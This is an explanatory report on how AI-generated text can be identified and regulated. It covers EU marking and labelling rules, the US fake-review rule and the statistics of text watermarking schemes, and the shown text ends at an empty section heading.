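# Identifying and Regulating AI-Generated Text: Rules at the Point of Writing and at the Point of Distribution

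## How AI text travels from model to reader, and where a rule can attach

AI-generated text is writing that a language model has produced, wholly or in part. Language models are the software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people use them for school essays, product reviews, job applications, scientific papers and news. The result usually looks like text a person wrote, so legislatures, schools, journals and online platforms have begun to write rules that would make its origin known or limit its use.

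A rule on AI-generated text can apply at the point of writing, where a model, the service that runs it and a person produce the text, or at the point of distribution, where a publisher, platform, search engine, shop, school or journal receives the text or passes it on. Choosing between them is difficult because the people who know for certain that a machine wrote a passage mostly have no say in where it goes, so whoever makes that decision mostly has to guess or take somebody's word.

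### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and 200 tokens come to about 150 English words. At each step the model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, write these probabilities as p(xₜ | x₍<t₎), the probability of token number t given every token before it. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a token that means "stop" or when the text reaches a set maximum length.

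Suppose a model drafting a news report has written "The council" and gives "voted" a probability of 0.5, "approved" 0.3, "agreed" 0.15, and everything else combined 0.05. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.5 produces "voted", one from 0.5 to 0.8 produces "approved", and so on. If the draw is 0.62, the software adds "approved", and the model continues from "The council approved". With the same notes, a draw of 0.4 would have produced "voted", and the rest of the sentence could have been different too.

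At some steps, only one continuation is likely. If the notes record a vote of 5 to 2, "2" has nearly all the probability after "by 5 votes to". Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) draws the same contrast between "The weather today was cold and", which can continue with "overcast" or "grey", and the title of Newton's *Principia*, which only one word can correctly complete.

The finished text contains no record of the probabilities or the draws. It is a string of ordinary characters that a person could also have typed. Any evidence of its origin must come from a pattern deliberately planted in the draws, a habit of phrasing, a stored copy, or a person who saw the text being generated and is willing to say so.

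### One article, followed along the chain

For example, a reporter at a local news site needs a 600-word article, about 800 tokens, on a town council's decision to let a developer build flats on a car park. She gives a chat service her notes and a transcript of the meeting and asks for a draft. An editor corrects a misspelt name, rewrites the opening and cuts a paragraph. The site publishes the article, and a resident shares it on a social network, quoting two sentences above the link.

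Newsrooms already work like this. At Cleveland.com, an "AI rewrite specialist" has used a chatbot since January 2026 to turn reporters' material into articles, and both he and the reporters check the results, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) reports that a commercial detector flagged about 9% of 186,000 articles published online by American newspapers in the summer of 2025 as wholly or partly AI-generated. Articles in the full collection averaged 787 tokens, almost exactly the length of the council article.

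The chain starts with the model developer, the company that trained the model. It can decide how the model's draws work, so it could build a mark into all of them. It knows nothing about this particular article unless it also runs the chat service. If it has released an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot see what people generate with their copies, and anyone running a copy can leave out the marking.

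The AI service receives the reporter's request and returns the draft. The developer often runs the service, but other companies can be involved. The Cleveland newsroom, for example, uses an in-house version of ChatGPT supplied by its parent company, Advance Local. The service has the best evidence of origin in the chain because both the request and the response pass through its computers. It could store every response and compare later texts with them. Dathathri and colleagues point out that this would take scale and coordination and would raise privacy concerns, because someone would have to keep everybody's conversations. Even then, its records would not show whether the reporter published the draft, rewrote it or threw it away.

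Only the writers, here the reporter and her editor, know which sentences the model drafted, which ones a person changed, and whether anybody checked the 5–2 vote against the minutes. No technical tool can recover this information. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that its model Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

A publisher may know everything about how its own newsroom used AI, if its staff tell it, but publishers vary widely in how much they pass on to readers. Cleveland.com runs AI-drafted stories under the reporter's byline alone, unless the reporter did very little of the work, and its editor compares AI to Microsoft Excel, which no newspaper discloses using. The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026) describes Tucson Daily Brief, a one-man site in Arizona that names both the model that drafted a city council report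 and the person who edited it. Daily News is a company that lets anyone start an AI-written local paper. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating local news* counted 45 of its titles in December 2026, eleven of them labelled as automated editions with no local editor. A school or journal that receives text from outside is worse placed than any of these publishers, because it has only the text and the author's word about how it was written.

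The social network receives an account, a link and two quoted sentences. Platforms often cannot tell whether AI was involved in the content they carry, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer that sorts AI rules by the party they bind. The reader knows only what the others chose to pass along and has few ways to check it. As of December 2026, Anthropic still restricts its watermark detector to bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers, media and educational organisations, plus some business customers, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

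A rule could ask something of everyone in this chain except the reader, and each duty has its own weak point.

| Party | What a rule could require | Where the duty runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Build marking into the model and supply a detector for it | Copies of open-weight models run outside its control |
| AI service | Mark each output, tell users they are dealing with AI, keep records | Writers can switch to a service that does none of this; records expose private conversations |
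| Writer | Tell the publisher or the reader that AI was used; answer for errors | Depends on honesty |
| Publisher | Label articles; have a person review them before publication | Text from outside contributors arrives with no reliable history |
| Platform | Keep marks and labels attached; label, slow or remove posts | Mistakes multiply with volume; users can move elsewhere |

European Union law has names for some of these parties. The provider is the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. The deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally. A media outlet whose editors use AI to help write the news is a deployer under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission does not treat a platform that merely transmits other people's content as a deployer,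 and only encourages it to preserve marks.

Curl and Rozenshtein apply a principle from accident law that places the duty on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. For the council article, that is clearly the news site, which can add one line under the headline. For ten thousand invented articles from anonymous accounts, the writer is the last person a regulator should rely on, and the duty may fall to a platform that has no good way to identify them. The principle is less useful for text than one would hope because it assumes that someone has both the knowledge and the control needed to prevent the harm.

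### The four tools

Marking means adding a machine-readable sign of AI origin that readers cannot see. The main form in text is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's word choices that only the right key or detector can find. Marking has to happen at the point of writing, and whoever runs the model must cooperate. The European Union has been phasing in a requirement for providers to mark AI text since August 2026.

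People often confuse two kinds of AI text detector. A watermark detector tests text for one specific watermark, so a detector built for Claude's watermark cannot identify text from a rival's model. A forensic detector works without a watermark, using only traits of the text, such as AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly", a tell that Anthropic mentions.

How far a detector can be trusted depends on two numbers. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags as AI-written. The base rate is the share of AI-written texts among all the texts checked. A false positive rate of 0.1% may be negligible for a single newsroom, but on a platform that carries ten million human-written posts a day, it means 10,000 posts are wrongly flagged daily. As the base rate falls, a larger share of the flagged texts are human-written.

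Disclosure relies on people instead of software. A disclosure duty requires a writer, publisher or platform to tell readers that AI was used, normally through a visible label. Disclosure costs almost nothing and can tell readers things no detector can, such as that a model wrote the draft and a named editor checked it. But it doesn't catch anyone who is willing to lie. *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to voluntary self-reporting on social media, arguing that the people whose use of AI does the most harm are the least likely to declare it.

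The remaining tool is a limit on distribution, which can be a ban, a cap on numbers, a lower place in search results or a feed, or removal. American legislators had already turned to such limits by 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *U.S. Legislative Trends in AI-Generated Content*, though mostly against deepfakes, which imitate a real person's face or voice. A limit that applies only to AI text depends on one of the other tools to identify that text, so it is subject to that tool's mistakes. A limit that applies regardless of origin avoids this problem. For example, a journal that accepts no more than two manuscripts a year from any author does not have to know who or what wrote them.

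### Why text is harder than images

Most of the marking technology in public use was developed for images. An image file can carry signed metadata that records where the file came from, and its millions of pixels can also hold a hidden pattern. A screenshot removes the metadata, but the pattern can survive.

The council article carries much less that could identify it as AI-generated. The draft the reporter copies out of the chat window is free-form text, a plain string of characters with no place to attach metadata. A watermark is copied too, because it is a pattern in the words themselves. But 800 tokens is a small sample, and many of those tokens (the names, the vote, the address of the car park) left the model no real choice and so hold no pattern. The two sentences quoted on the social network may amount to 50 tokens, and according to the law firm Freshfields's summary, the European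 code of practice on marking does not require companies to watermark free-form text under 200 tokens.

Rewording can also remove a watermark. A second model can paraphrase the article in seconds, and the paraphrase serves the same purpose as the original. According to Anthropic, light editing probably leaves some of a watermark in place, while replacing every word removes it. Newsrooms routinely edit text, so they can weaken a watermark without trying to. Companies have concentrated on media that are easier to watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking was still focused mainly on images and audio.

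### What the rule is meant to achieve

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish between two possible goals of labelling, telling people how something was made and stopping people from being misled, whatever made it. They were writing about images, audio and video, but the distinction also applies to text and clears up much of the confusion in this area.

The first goal includes preventing deception about authorship. A reader who assumes the reporter wrote every sentence of the council article is mistaken, even if every fact in the article is right. Some readers mind that a good deal and others don't. For a school essay or a personal letter, who wrote it may be most of what matters.

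With fraud, by contrast, the origin of the text hardly matters. A fake review cheats the buyer whether a person or a model wrote it, and existing law mostly covers it. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a lawyer who must verify citations wherever they came from. The best argument for an AI-specific rule against fraud is that models make it cheap, which could increase its volume.

Limiting the volume of AI text is an aim in its own right, because too many submissions can overwhelm an editor, a teacher or a council clerk even when each text is honest and harmless. Volume can grow quickly in local news. Kennedy, who writes the blog Media Nation, noted in November 2026 that four AI news networks were covering one town, Lexington, Massachusetts.

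Manipulation of opinion often relies on volume too, but it also involves pretence. If someone uses a model to turn the council article into 500 differently worded letters of protest and signs them with invented names, the council will misjudge what the town thinks. A label on the original article would not prevent this.

These aims can conflict. Wittenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered people's belief in true headlines as well as false ones. A legislator who requires AI labels so that fewer people believe false news would also make people less likely to believe the accurate council article, and the labels wouldn't apply to a false story written by a person. The European Commission lists impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud together as the risks that its transparency duties should reduce. It would be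 hard to reduce all of these with a mark and a label, and a drafter who first names one of those harms will find it much easier to decide which texts the rule has to cover.

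## Deciding which text the rule should cover

Suppose the editor replaced 90 of the council article's 600 words. The model then chose 85% of the wording, but nearly all of the facts came from the reporter's notes and the transcript, and the editor is responsible for the result. Whether the article is "AI-generated" depends on which of these the rule's drafter cares about (wording, facts or responsibility), and each is a matter of degree.

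A percentage threshold is a poor way to decide which text the rule should cover. If a rule applies to text that is more than half machine-written, somebody has to keep the model's draft and compare it with the published version. A writer can also avoid the rule by padding the article with human-written text until the machine-written share drops. That share is also a bad guide to harm, since an article can be 95% human-written and still contain a quotation that the model invented.

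### Six cases and three tests

A drafter can choose among three tests for which text the rule covers. A word test covers text if a model chose the wording. An ideas test covers text if a model supplied the substance, meaning the claims, the argument and their order. A responsibility test covers text unless a person has checked it and will answer for it.

| Case | Word test | Ideas test | Responsibility test |
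|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt, output untouched | In | In | In, unless someone checks and signs it |
| Human draft, grammar fixed | Out | Out | Out |
| Human draft, rewritten by a model | In | Out | Out, if the writer checks the result |
| Machine translation of a human text | In | Out | In, unless someone who knows both languages checks it |
| Human text built on an AI outline | Out | Partly in | Out |
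| AI text retyped by hand | In | In | In, unless someone checks and signs it |

Suppose a resident types "write a letter objecting to the flats on the car park" into a chatbot and sends the result to the council without reading it. He has contributed a topic and a side, and all three tests cover the letter. If he reads it first, agrees with every line and signs it, a responsibility test exempts it, even though the text is the same. That might satisfy a council clerk who wants to know what residents think, but it would not satisfy a teacher marking the same letter as homework.

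Text that a machine has corrected only for grammar is easy to exclude from the rule. A test based on who chose the words still needs some tolerance, because a rule that applied to any machine-chosen word would cover every text a spellchecker had corrected.

The tests give different answers when a model rewrites a person's draft. Another resident writes an angry, rambling page, and a model turns it into four clean paragraphs. Nearly every word is new, but the objections are still hers. The ideas test gives the right answer for the clerk but the wrong one for a teacher of writing, because choosing the words was part of the student's assignment.

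In machine translation, the machine chooses every word and, if it works properly, contributes no ideas. This complicates responsibility, because an author who cannot read the target language cannot check the translation, even if she is willing to sign it.

In the reverse case, a student asks an AI for a thesis and five headings, then writes every sentence himself. A rule based on who wrote the words would classify the essay as human-written, and a watermark could not reveal the AI's role because the essay contains none of the model's sentences. But if the essay was meant to show that he can build an argument, the model produced the part being assessed.

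Retyping an AI text by hand does not change the result under any of the three tests, but careless drafting can make it a loophole. If a rule applies to "files produced by an AI system", or a school accepts a document's typing history as proof of authorship, someone can quickly avoid the rule by retyping the text.

Software can help with only the word test, because text doesn't reliably show who supplied the ideas or who takes responsibility for it. This is a good reason to use a word test for duties on software companies, but a weak reason to use one for a student or a newspaper, who can be asked what they did.

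### Where the European Commission draws the line

The EU's AI Act starts with a broad rule that providers must mark text their systems have generated or manipulated. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026, this includes text that mixes human and AI writing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the most detailed account so far of the limits of the marking duty, which they define mainly through exclusions. The law firm Paul, Weiss distinguishes outputs that fall outside the duty altogether from outputs that are exempt because the system only edited what a person had written.

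Very short outputs fall outside the marking duty. The Commission's examples are single words, image captions, interface labels and alt-text (the image descriptions that screen readers use), and it gives no word count. The EU's code of practice has a separate threshold of 200 tokens, below which companies that follow the code need not watermark text. An AI-written product review of 100 words, about 130 tokens, is much more than a caption, so the marking duty appears to apply to it, but under the code it goes out unmarked in practice. Paul, Weiss notes that the threshold may come down as watermarking improves. The gap between the duty and the code reflects the limits of the technology and isn't a finding that short texts are harmless.

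The Commission also excludes source code, including comments in ordinary language that form an integral part of it. Messages exchanged only between machines, such as those between AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), are excluded too, as long as no person sees them. The Commission reasons that marking exists to help people recognise AI content, so it is pointless for content that people will not read or act on.

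"Closed environments" covers several situations, and the relief differs:

- In closed production workflows, for example for films, games or advertising, only the final output needs a mark.
- An internal business system needs no marking at all if its output is strictly technical, if only a limited, pre-defined group of professionals inside the organisations concerned will see it, and if safeguards keep it from leaving. All three conditions must hold. Public and consumer-facing systems cannot use this exclusion, so a private memo drafted in an ordinary chatbot does not qualify.
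- A system sealed inside a physical product, such as a car's navigation, still has to mark its output, but less robust metadata can be enough.

The exception for standard editing is harder to apply. It allows small edits for grammar, readability and format that create nothing new. Under the Commission's general definition, editing goes too far when material changes affect the content's "meaning, style or intent". The Commission's examples of text that needs marking include summaries and rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning". A change to any one element is enough under the definition, while the rewriting example describes a change to all three. The angry resident's letter kept its meaning but changed in style and structure, so it needs a mark under the definition but arguably not under the example.

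The Commission wants a case-by-case assessment of whether a change is substantial. A court can make that assessment, but a chat service would have to make it for every reply, because the exception applies to each lightly edited text even when the same system also writes articles from scratch. It would be simpler to mark everything, which the exception doesn't forbid, but then a human essay with its commas corrected would carry the same mark as a letter generated from a one-line prompt.

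The Commission also exempts AI-generated translations from marking, listing them with spellchecking as minor alterations. That makes sense only if the test is whether the ideas have changed, because translation replaces the words. The exemption leaves a gap, since if one company's model generates an article in French and another company's tool translates it into English, the tool's provider has no duty to mark the English version.

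The exemption does not apply to publishers' separate duty to label certain texts for readers. The Commission's example of a translation exempt from that duty is one that a person has reviewed, which implies that an unreviewed translation on a matter of public interest needs a label. A single definition of "AI-generated text" will therefore be wrong for one of the two duties.

### Why the EU dropped "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted"

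For a few months the EU had a formal two-step scale. It appeared in the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), the first draft of the code of practice, which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the Act. Publishers and other deployers who signed the code would have had to classify the content they disclosed as "fully AI-generated" or "AI-assisted". "Fully AI-generated" meant content the system made autonomously, without authentic human-authored material. "AI-assisted" meant mixed work, and text qualified only if the system "substantially impacts the content".

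The second class was very broad. It covered AI rewriting and summaries of human text, AI passages added to a human article, and imitations of a particular person's style. The border between the classes was also unclear. The council article would have counted as AI-assisted because the model worked from a reporter's notes. But the draft also treated content generated from prompts as fully AI-generated, and a reporter can paste her notes into a prompt, so the same article could have fit either class.

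The second draft, in March 2026, dropped these classes. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes the taxonomy as "completely removed" and calls the new version simpler, more flexible and less burdensome. In *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), the experts who chaired the drafting, gave no specific reason for removing the taxonomy. They explained that they had made elements going beyond the Act voluntary and had left questions about the scope of key definitions to the Commission's guidelines.

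The text of the Act probably explains most of it. Article 50 imposes the same duty to disclose whether AI "generated or manipulated" the text, so the classes added work without changing who had to disclose. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) argues that the sorting would have been a significant and continuing burden. The human-rights group WITNESS (2026), which wanted more transparency, also criticised the first draft. It objected to any suggestion that content is either "made by AI" or "made by human". It also warned that readers might not understand the steps of a graded icon, and asked for a single interactive icon that opens a "recipe" of human and AI contributions.

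*What Counts as AI-Generated?*, from the newsletter aicentral, offered a less charitable explanation, arguing that the Commission had tried to define the most important boundary in the scheme, failed, and removed it. This argument has some merit. The newsletter also complained that companies had no criteria for deciding where a label belongs. The July guidelines have since supplied some, but they rely mainly on a case-by-case test, so the boundary is still not firm.

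The final code of June 2026 keeps the distinction in its optional icons. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists three: a basic icon, one for fully AI-generated content and one for AI-modified content. According to the Commission's advice, reproduced in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the "fully" icon is for text with no human-created elements or editorial control apart from prompting, and the "modified" icon is for existing human work that AI has partly changed. The council article fits neither description well, because an editor worked on it and there was no human article to modify, but it could carry the basic icon. The two categories are harmless as an option for clear cases and may even be useful, since people in user tests did better with the basic icon when it had a text label such as "modified". They were a bad basis for a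 duty because so much ordinary writing fits neither clearly.

### Leaving origin out: the American rule on fake reviews

A drafter can avoid all these definitions by regulating the harm, regardless of who or what wrote the text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, does this for fake reviews. Its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, in force since October 2024, prohibits businesses from buying or selling them. According to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024), a review is fake if it misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they had experience of the product or business, or what that experience was.

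AI is not part of the definition. The rule has no requirements specific to AI but applies to AI-generated reviews like any others, as Mintz's *FTC Cracks Down on AI-Generated Fake Reviews* (2024) explains. The FTC did have such reviews in mind. JD Supra quotes it as expecting the rule to "deter AI-generated fake reviews", and summaries of the rule give them as an example of reviews by someone who does not exist.

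The six cases no longer matter under a rule like this. A hotel guest who has a model turn notes from her three-night stay into a glowing review has misrepresented nothing, while a hotel that publishes praise from an invented guest breaks the rule even if the manager typed every word. The rule requires no detector or definition of "assisted", and it will not go out of date when models change.

The FTC needs proof that a review is false, which is hard to get for thousands of short posts from strangers. It can seek civil penalties only against "knowing" violators, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Finalizes Rule on "Fake Reviews"*. Enforcement also tends to come after buyers have been misled. But a rule about origin would not supply the missing proof, because showing that a model wrote a review doesn't show whether the guest stayed at the hotel. The FTC's rule also prohibits buying and selling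 reviews, so investigators can look for payments, which are better evidence than prose style. For fraud, the harm-based rule is clearly better.

It helps much less where nobody has lied about a product or a fact, as when honest letters overwhelm a council clerk. A student's essay can be accurate throughout and still not be the student's own work. A drafter could prohibit misrepresenting authorship, but would then have to define authorship, which would raise the same problem in all six cases again.

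The argument for a rule based on origin is strongest for the AI service, which has to act before it knows what the text is for. When a model writes a paragraph praising a hotel, its provider knows that the model wrote it but cannot tell whether the user stayed there. A duty to mark text at the point of writing therefore has to depend on origin.

A serious objection to such a rule is that it treats an honest guest who uses AI to write a hotel review the same as a hotel that uses AI to fake one, and misses a manager who types fake reviews himself. If readers take the mark as a warning, they will distrust honest users of AI because of the dishonest ones. Defenders can reply that an invisible mark neither implies wrongdoing nor harms the writer until somebody attaches a consequence to it, so the law can require marks on a wide range of text and limit labels or penalties to a smaller part of it.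 The EU already does some of this. An AI-generated fantasy novel falls under the marking duty, but the Commission says it falls outside the duty to label text for readers. The reply holds only while schools, shops and platforms don't treat the mark as evidence of wrongdoing, and a marking rule cannot stop them from doing so.

### Questions that fix the scope

A drafter needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

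1. Would the harm be the same if a person had written the text? If so, "AI" probably does not belong in the definition.
2. If origin does matter, is the concern the wording, the ideas, or the lack of anyone who will answer for the text?
3. Which operations take a text in or out? "Summarise", "translate" and "correct grammar" are easier to apply than "substantial" or a percentage.
4. Who has to classify the text, and can they see enough of how it was written to do so?
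5. Is there a minimum length, and does it exist because short texts are harmless or because watermarks don't work on them? In the second case, someone needs the power to lower it.
6. Does private use count? In the EU a student who uses AI for homework has no duties under the Act, while the provider of the system still has to mark the output.
7. Does the date of generation or of publication decide? Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that public-interest text generated before 2 August 2026 but published on or after that date still needs a label, unless it has been through editorial control.

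## Marking text while the model writes it

A chat service hides a text watermark in the random draw that picks each token. Normally a random number generator supplies the number for that draw. A watermarking service instead computes it from a secret key and the previous few tokens, using a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. Someone with the key can later recompute the numbers, without the prompt or the model, and test whether the tokens follow them more closely than expected by chance.

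The three best-known methods differ in how they use the computed numbers to choose a word, and this determines whether the watermark changes the model's writing.

### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, set out the method that most explanations of watermarking still use. At each step it works like this:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, as it always does.
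2. The software uses the key and the preceding token, or the last few tokens, to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ (gamma), often one half.
3. It adds a constant, δ (delta), to the raw score of every green token. With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise about 7.4 times.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The next step gets new lists.

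In the council article, "voted" had a probability of 50%, "approved" 30% and "agreed" 15%. Suppose "voted" is red, "approved" and "agreed" are green, and the remaining 5% is split evenly between red and green words. With δ = 2, the probability of "voted" falls to 12% and that of "approved" rises to 55%. The lists change with the preceding word, so "voted" may be green elsewhere, and readers can't spot a fixed set of favoured words. If "2" has a probability of 99.9% after "by 5 votes to", it keeps more than 99% even when it is red. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a harsher version that bans red tokens outright, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

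To test a text, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. People writing without the key land on green about γ of the time. If G of the text's T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the green count exceeds what chance would give. With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text should have about 100 green tokens. If it has 130, z is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen to about 3 in 100,000 human-written texts. The same 65% share of green tokens in a 50-token text gives a z of only 2.1, and about one human-written text in 60 would score that high by luck.

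They tested the method by having OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, continue about 500 news-like texts for 200 tokens each. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, about 160 of the 200 tokens were green on average, and 98.4% of the continuations scored above 4. With δ = 1, only 76.7% did. They saw no false positives in either run.

The theoretical false positive rate assumes that each token is independent evidence, but repetition can violate that assumption. If "Obama" is by chance green after "Barack", a human-written profile that uses the full name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from that one pairing. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this. Anyone who relies on a detector's stated error rate should ask whether the detector does so, because contracts, minutes and liturgy repeat many phrases.

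### Aaronson's rule

A larger δ makes the green-list watermark easier to detect but changes the model's wording more. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI, found a way to avoid this trade-off. He described the idea publicly in November 2022 in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* and gave the formula a few months later in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

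For each candidate token, the software computes a number r between 0 and 1 from the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate. It then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that candidate.

Suppose the model is choosing between "overcast", with p = 0.6, and "grey", with p = 0.4, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.7. The score is 0.5^(1/0.6), or about 0.31, for "overcast" and 0.7^(1/0.4), or about 0.41, for "grey", so the software writes "grey". An unlikely token has a large exponent, so its score is close to zero unless its r is very close to 1.

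This doesn't change the model's word probabilities for anyone without the key, to whom the r values are uniformly random. The score for "overcast" falls below any given x between 0 and 1 with probability x^0.6, so its density at x is 0.6x^(−0.4). The score for "grey" falls below x with probability x^0.4. The chance that "overcast" wins is the integral from 0 to 1 of its density times the probability that "grey" scores lower. The powers of x cancel, leaving exactly 0.6.

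The detector can't calculate p without the prompt. Instead, it recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up log(1/(1 − r)). In human-written text, the r values are spread evenly and each token contributes 1 on average (using natural logarithms). Watermarked text scores higher because the rule favours tokens with high r. The average contribution rises to 1.5 where the model had two equally likely words, but stays at 1 where it had only one possible word.

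A drawback of this method is that fixing the key removes all randomness, so the same prompt produces the same answer every time. Aaronson suggested mixing some true randomness back in and accepting a weaker watermark.

### SynthID-Text and its test on Gemini users

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, picks each token by a knockout tournament. In the three-round example that Dathathri and colleagues give, the software first draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities, possibly including repeats of the same token. It uses the key and the last four tokens to assign every token a 0 or a 1 for each round. In each round, it pairs the remaining candidates at random, keeps the one with the higher value from each pair, and breaks ties at random. The candidate left after the third round becomes the next token in the text.

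Most of the published experiments used 30 rounds. Actually drawing the candidates would take more than a billion per token, but the software can calculate the effect on the probabilities directly. On the model that was timed, this added 0.57% to the time per token.

One round between "overcast" (0.6) and "grey" (0.4) shows why the odds survive:

| "overcast" has | "grey" has | Chance that "overcast" wins |
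|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84% (it loses only if both candidates are "grey") |
| 0 | 1 | 36% (it wins only if both candidates are "overcast") |
| the same value | the same value | 60% |

The first two cases each occur a quarter of the time and ties occur half the time, so the average is still 60% (0.21 + 0.09 + 0.30). But the winner now has the value 1 in 62% of cases instead of 50%. The detector averages these values over all tokens and rounds, then checks whether the average is too far above one half.

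Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on Gemini users. They sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. As a share of all ratings, thumbs-up was 0.01% higher and thumbs-down 0.02% lower for the watermarked model, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and had no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

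Because assignment was random, the Gemini test is good evidence that watermarking doesn't damage answers in ways ordinary users notice and bother to report. It is weak evidence about subtle losses, because few people click thumbs-down over a slightly worse word. The side-by-side study tested quality more closely, but on a much smaller model, Gemma 7B.

### Why length and freedom of choice matter

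With γ = 0.5, the green-list formula simplifies to z = 2(s − 0.5)√T, where s is the share of green tokens. Because z grows with the square root of length, a signal half as strong needs four times as much text. At the lengths below, a typical text just reaches z = 4. About half of such texts would fall short, so a dependable detector needs longer texts.

| Green share | Tokens needed | Roughly, in words |
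|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45 | 35 |
| 65% | 178 | 135 |
| 60% | 400 | 300 |
| 55% | 1,600 | 1,200 |

For a given strength of watermark, the green share depends on how much choice the model had. This is measured by entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly over the candidates. Aaronson told AXRP that he had proved a version of the same relationship for his method. The number of tokens needed for detection grows as log(1/α)/h², where h is the average entropy per token and α is the error rate the user will accept. Halving the entropy quadruples the length needed, while lowering the accepted error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. A drafter can therefore require a very low false positive rate with a fairly modest increase in length, but can't require detection in text that left the model no choice.

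The tournament's signal weakens quickly as the model becomes more certain of its next word. If the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" a 40% chance, one round raises the share of 1s from 50% to 62%. If it is 99% sure of one word, the share rises only to 50.5%. That increase is about a twenty-fourth as large, so it would take nearly 600 times as many tokens to detect the watermark equally reliably.

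Factual text and code often leave a model little choice of words. A model asked for the first 200 prime numbers can choose almost nothing except the spacing, and a person and a model would write the line "for (i=0; i<n; i++)" the same way. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that their detector's misses were concentrated in text of this kind. When they set aside the quarter of outputs with the lowest entropy, they detected all the rest. A passage about the Bee Gees scored 12.7, while a hockey report made up largely of timestamps in a fixed format scored 2.4. A footballer's quotation that the model had memorised scored −1.1, which was arguably correct because the words were a person's.

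The council article is somewhere in between. Suppose half of its 800 tokens are names, figures and fixed phrases with no signal, and 65% of the other half are green. Then 460 of the 800 tokens are green and z is 4.2, the same as for 200 tokens of freely chosen prose. The two sentences quoted on the social network, at 50 tokens with the same mixture, would score about 1.1, and one in seven human-written texts scores at least that high.

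The early laboratory results probably overstate how well the method works. Dathathri and colleagues point out that larger and more advanced models tend to have fewer likely choices for the next word, and that training on human feedback can narrow those choices further. A detection rate measured on OPT-1.3B in 2023 doesn't carry over to a 2026 model. Anthropic warns that its watermark works badly on small samples but doesn't say how small. The Next Web (2026) suggested that the pattern shows at 500 to 1,000 words, well above the 200 tokens at which the EU's code starts to call for a watermark.

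Researchers have tried three ways to get stronger evidence of a watermark from short texts. The crudest is to bias the model more strongly toward green tokens. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, 28 of 36 tokens are green, where chance would give 9, for a z-score of 7.4. The passage also contains the garbled line "Good speech frequency and energy rate reduction", though a model of that age could write such things without a watermark.

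Other methods aim to collect more evidence from each token without favoring certain tokens more strongly. SynthID-Text uses many rounds for this purpose. At equal text length, it detected more watermarked text than Aaronson's method, and its advantage was larger where the model had less choice. *BiMark* (2025) returns to green lists but flips a coin to decide which tokens count as green, so that no word gains on average, and stacks several layers of such flips. This approach has a limit. Each round of SynthID-Text's tournament uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less and less evidence.

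A detector can also abstain when the score is unclear. Dathathri and colleagues describe one that does this to hold its error rates to a chosen level. In their example, among the texts it judges, it catches 95% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It abstains more often on shorter texts. This detector is the most useful of the three for a school or a regulator, because it can report that a text is too short to judge instead of forcing a yes or no that 50 tokens can't support.

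### Do watermarks make writing worse?

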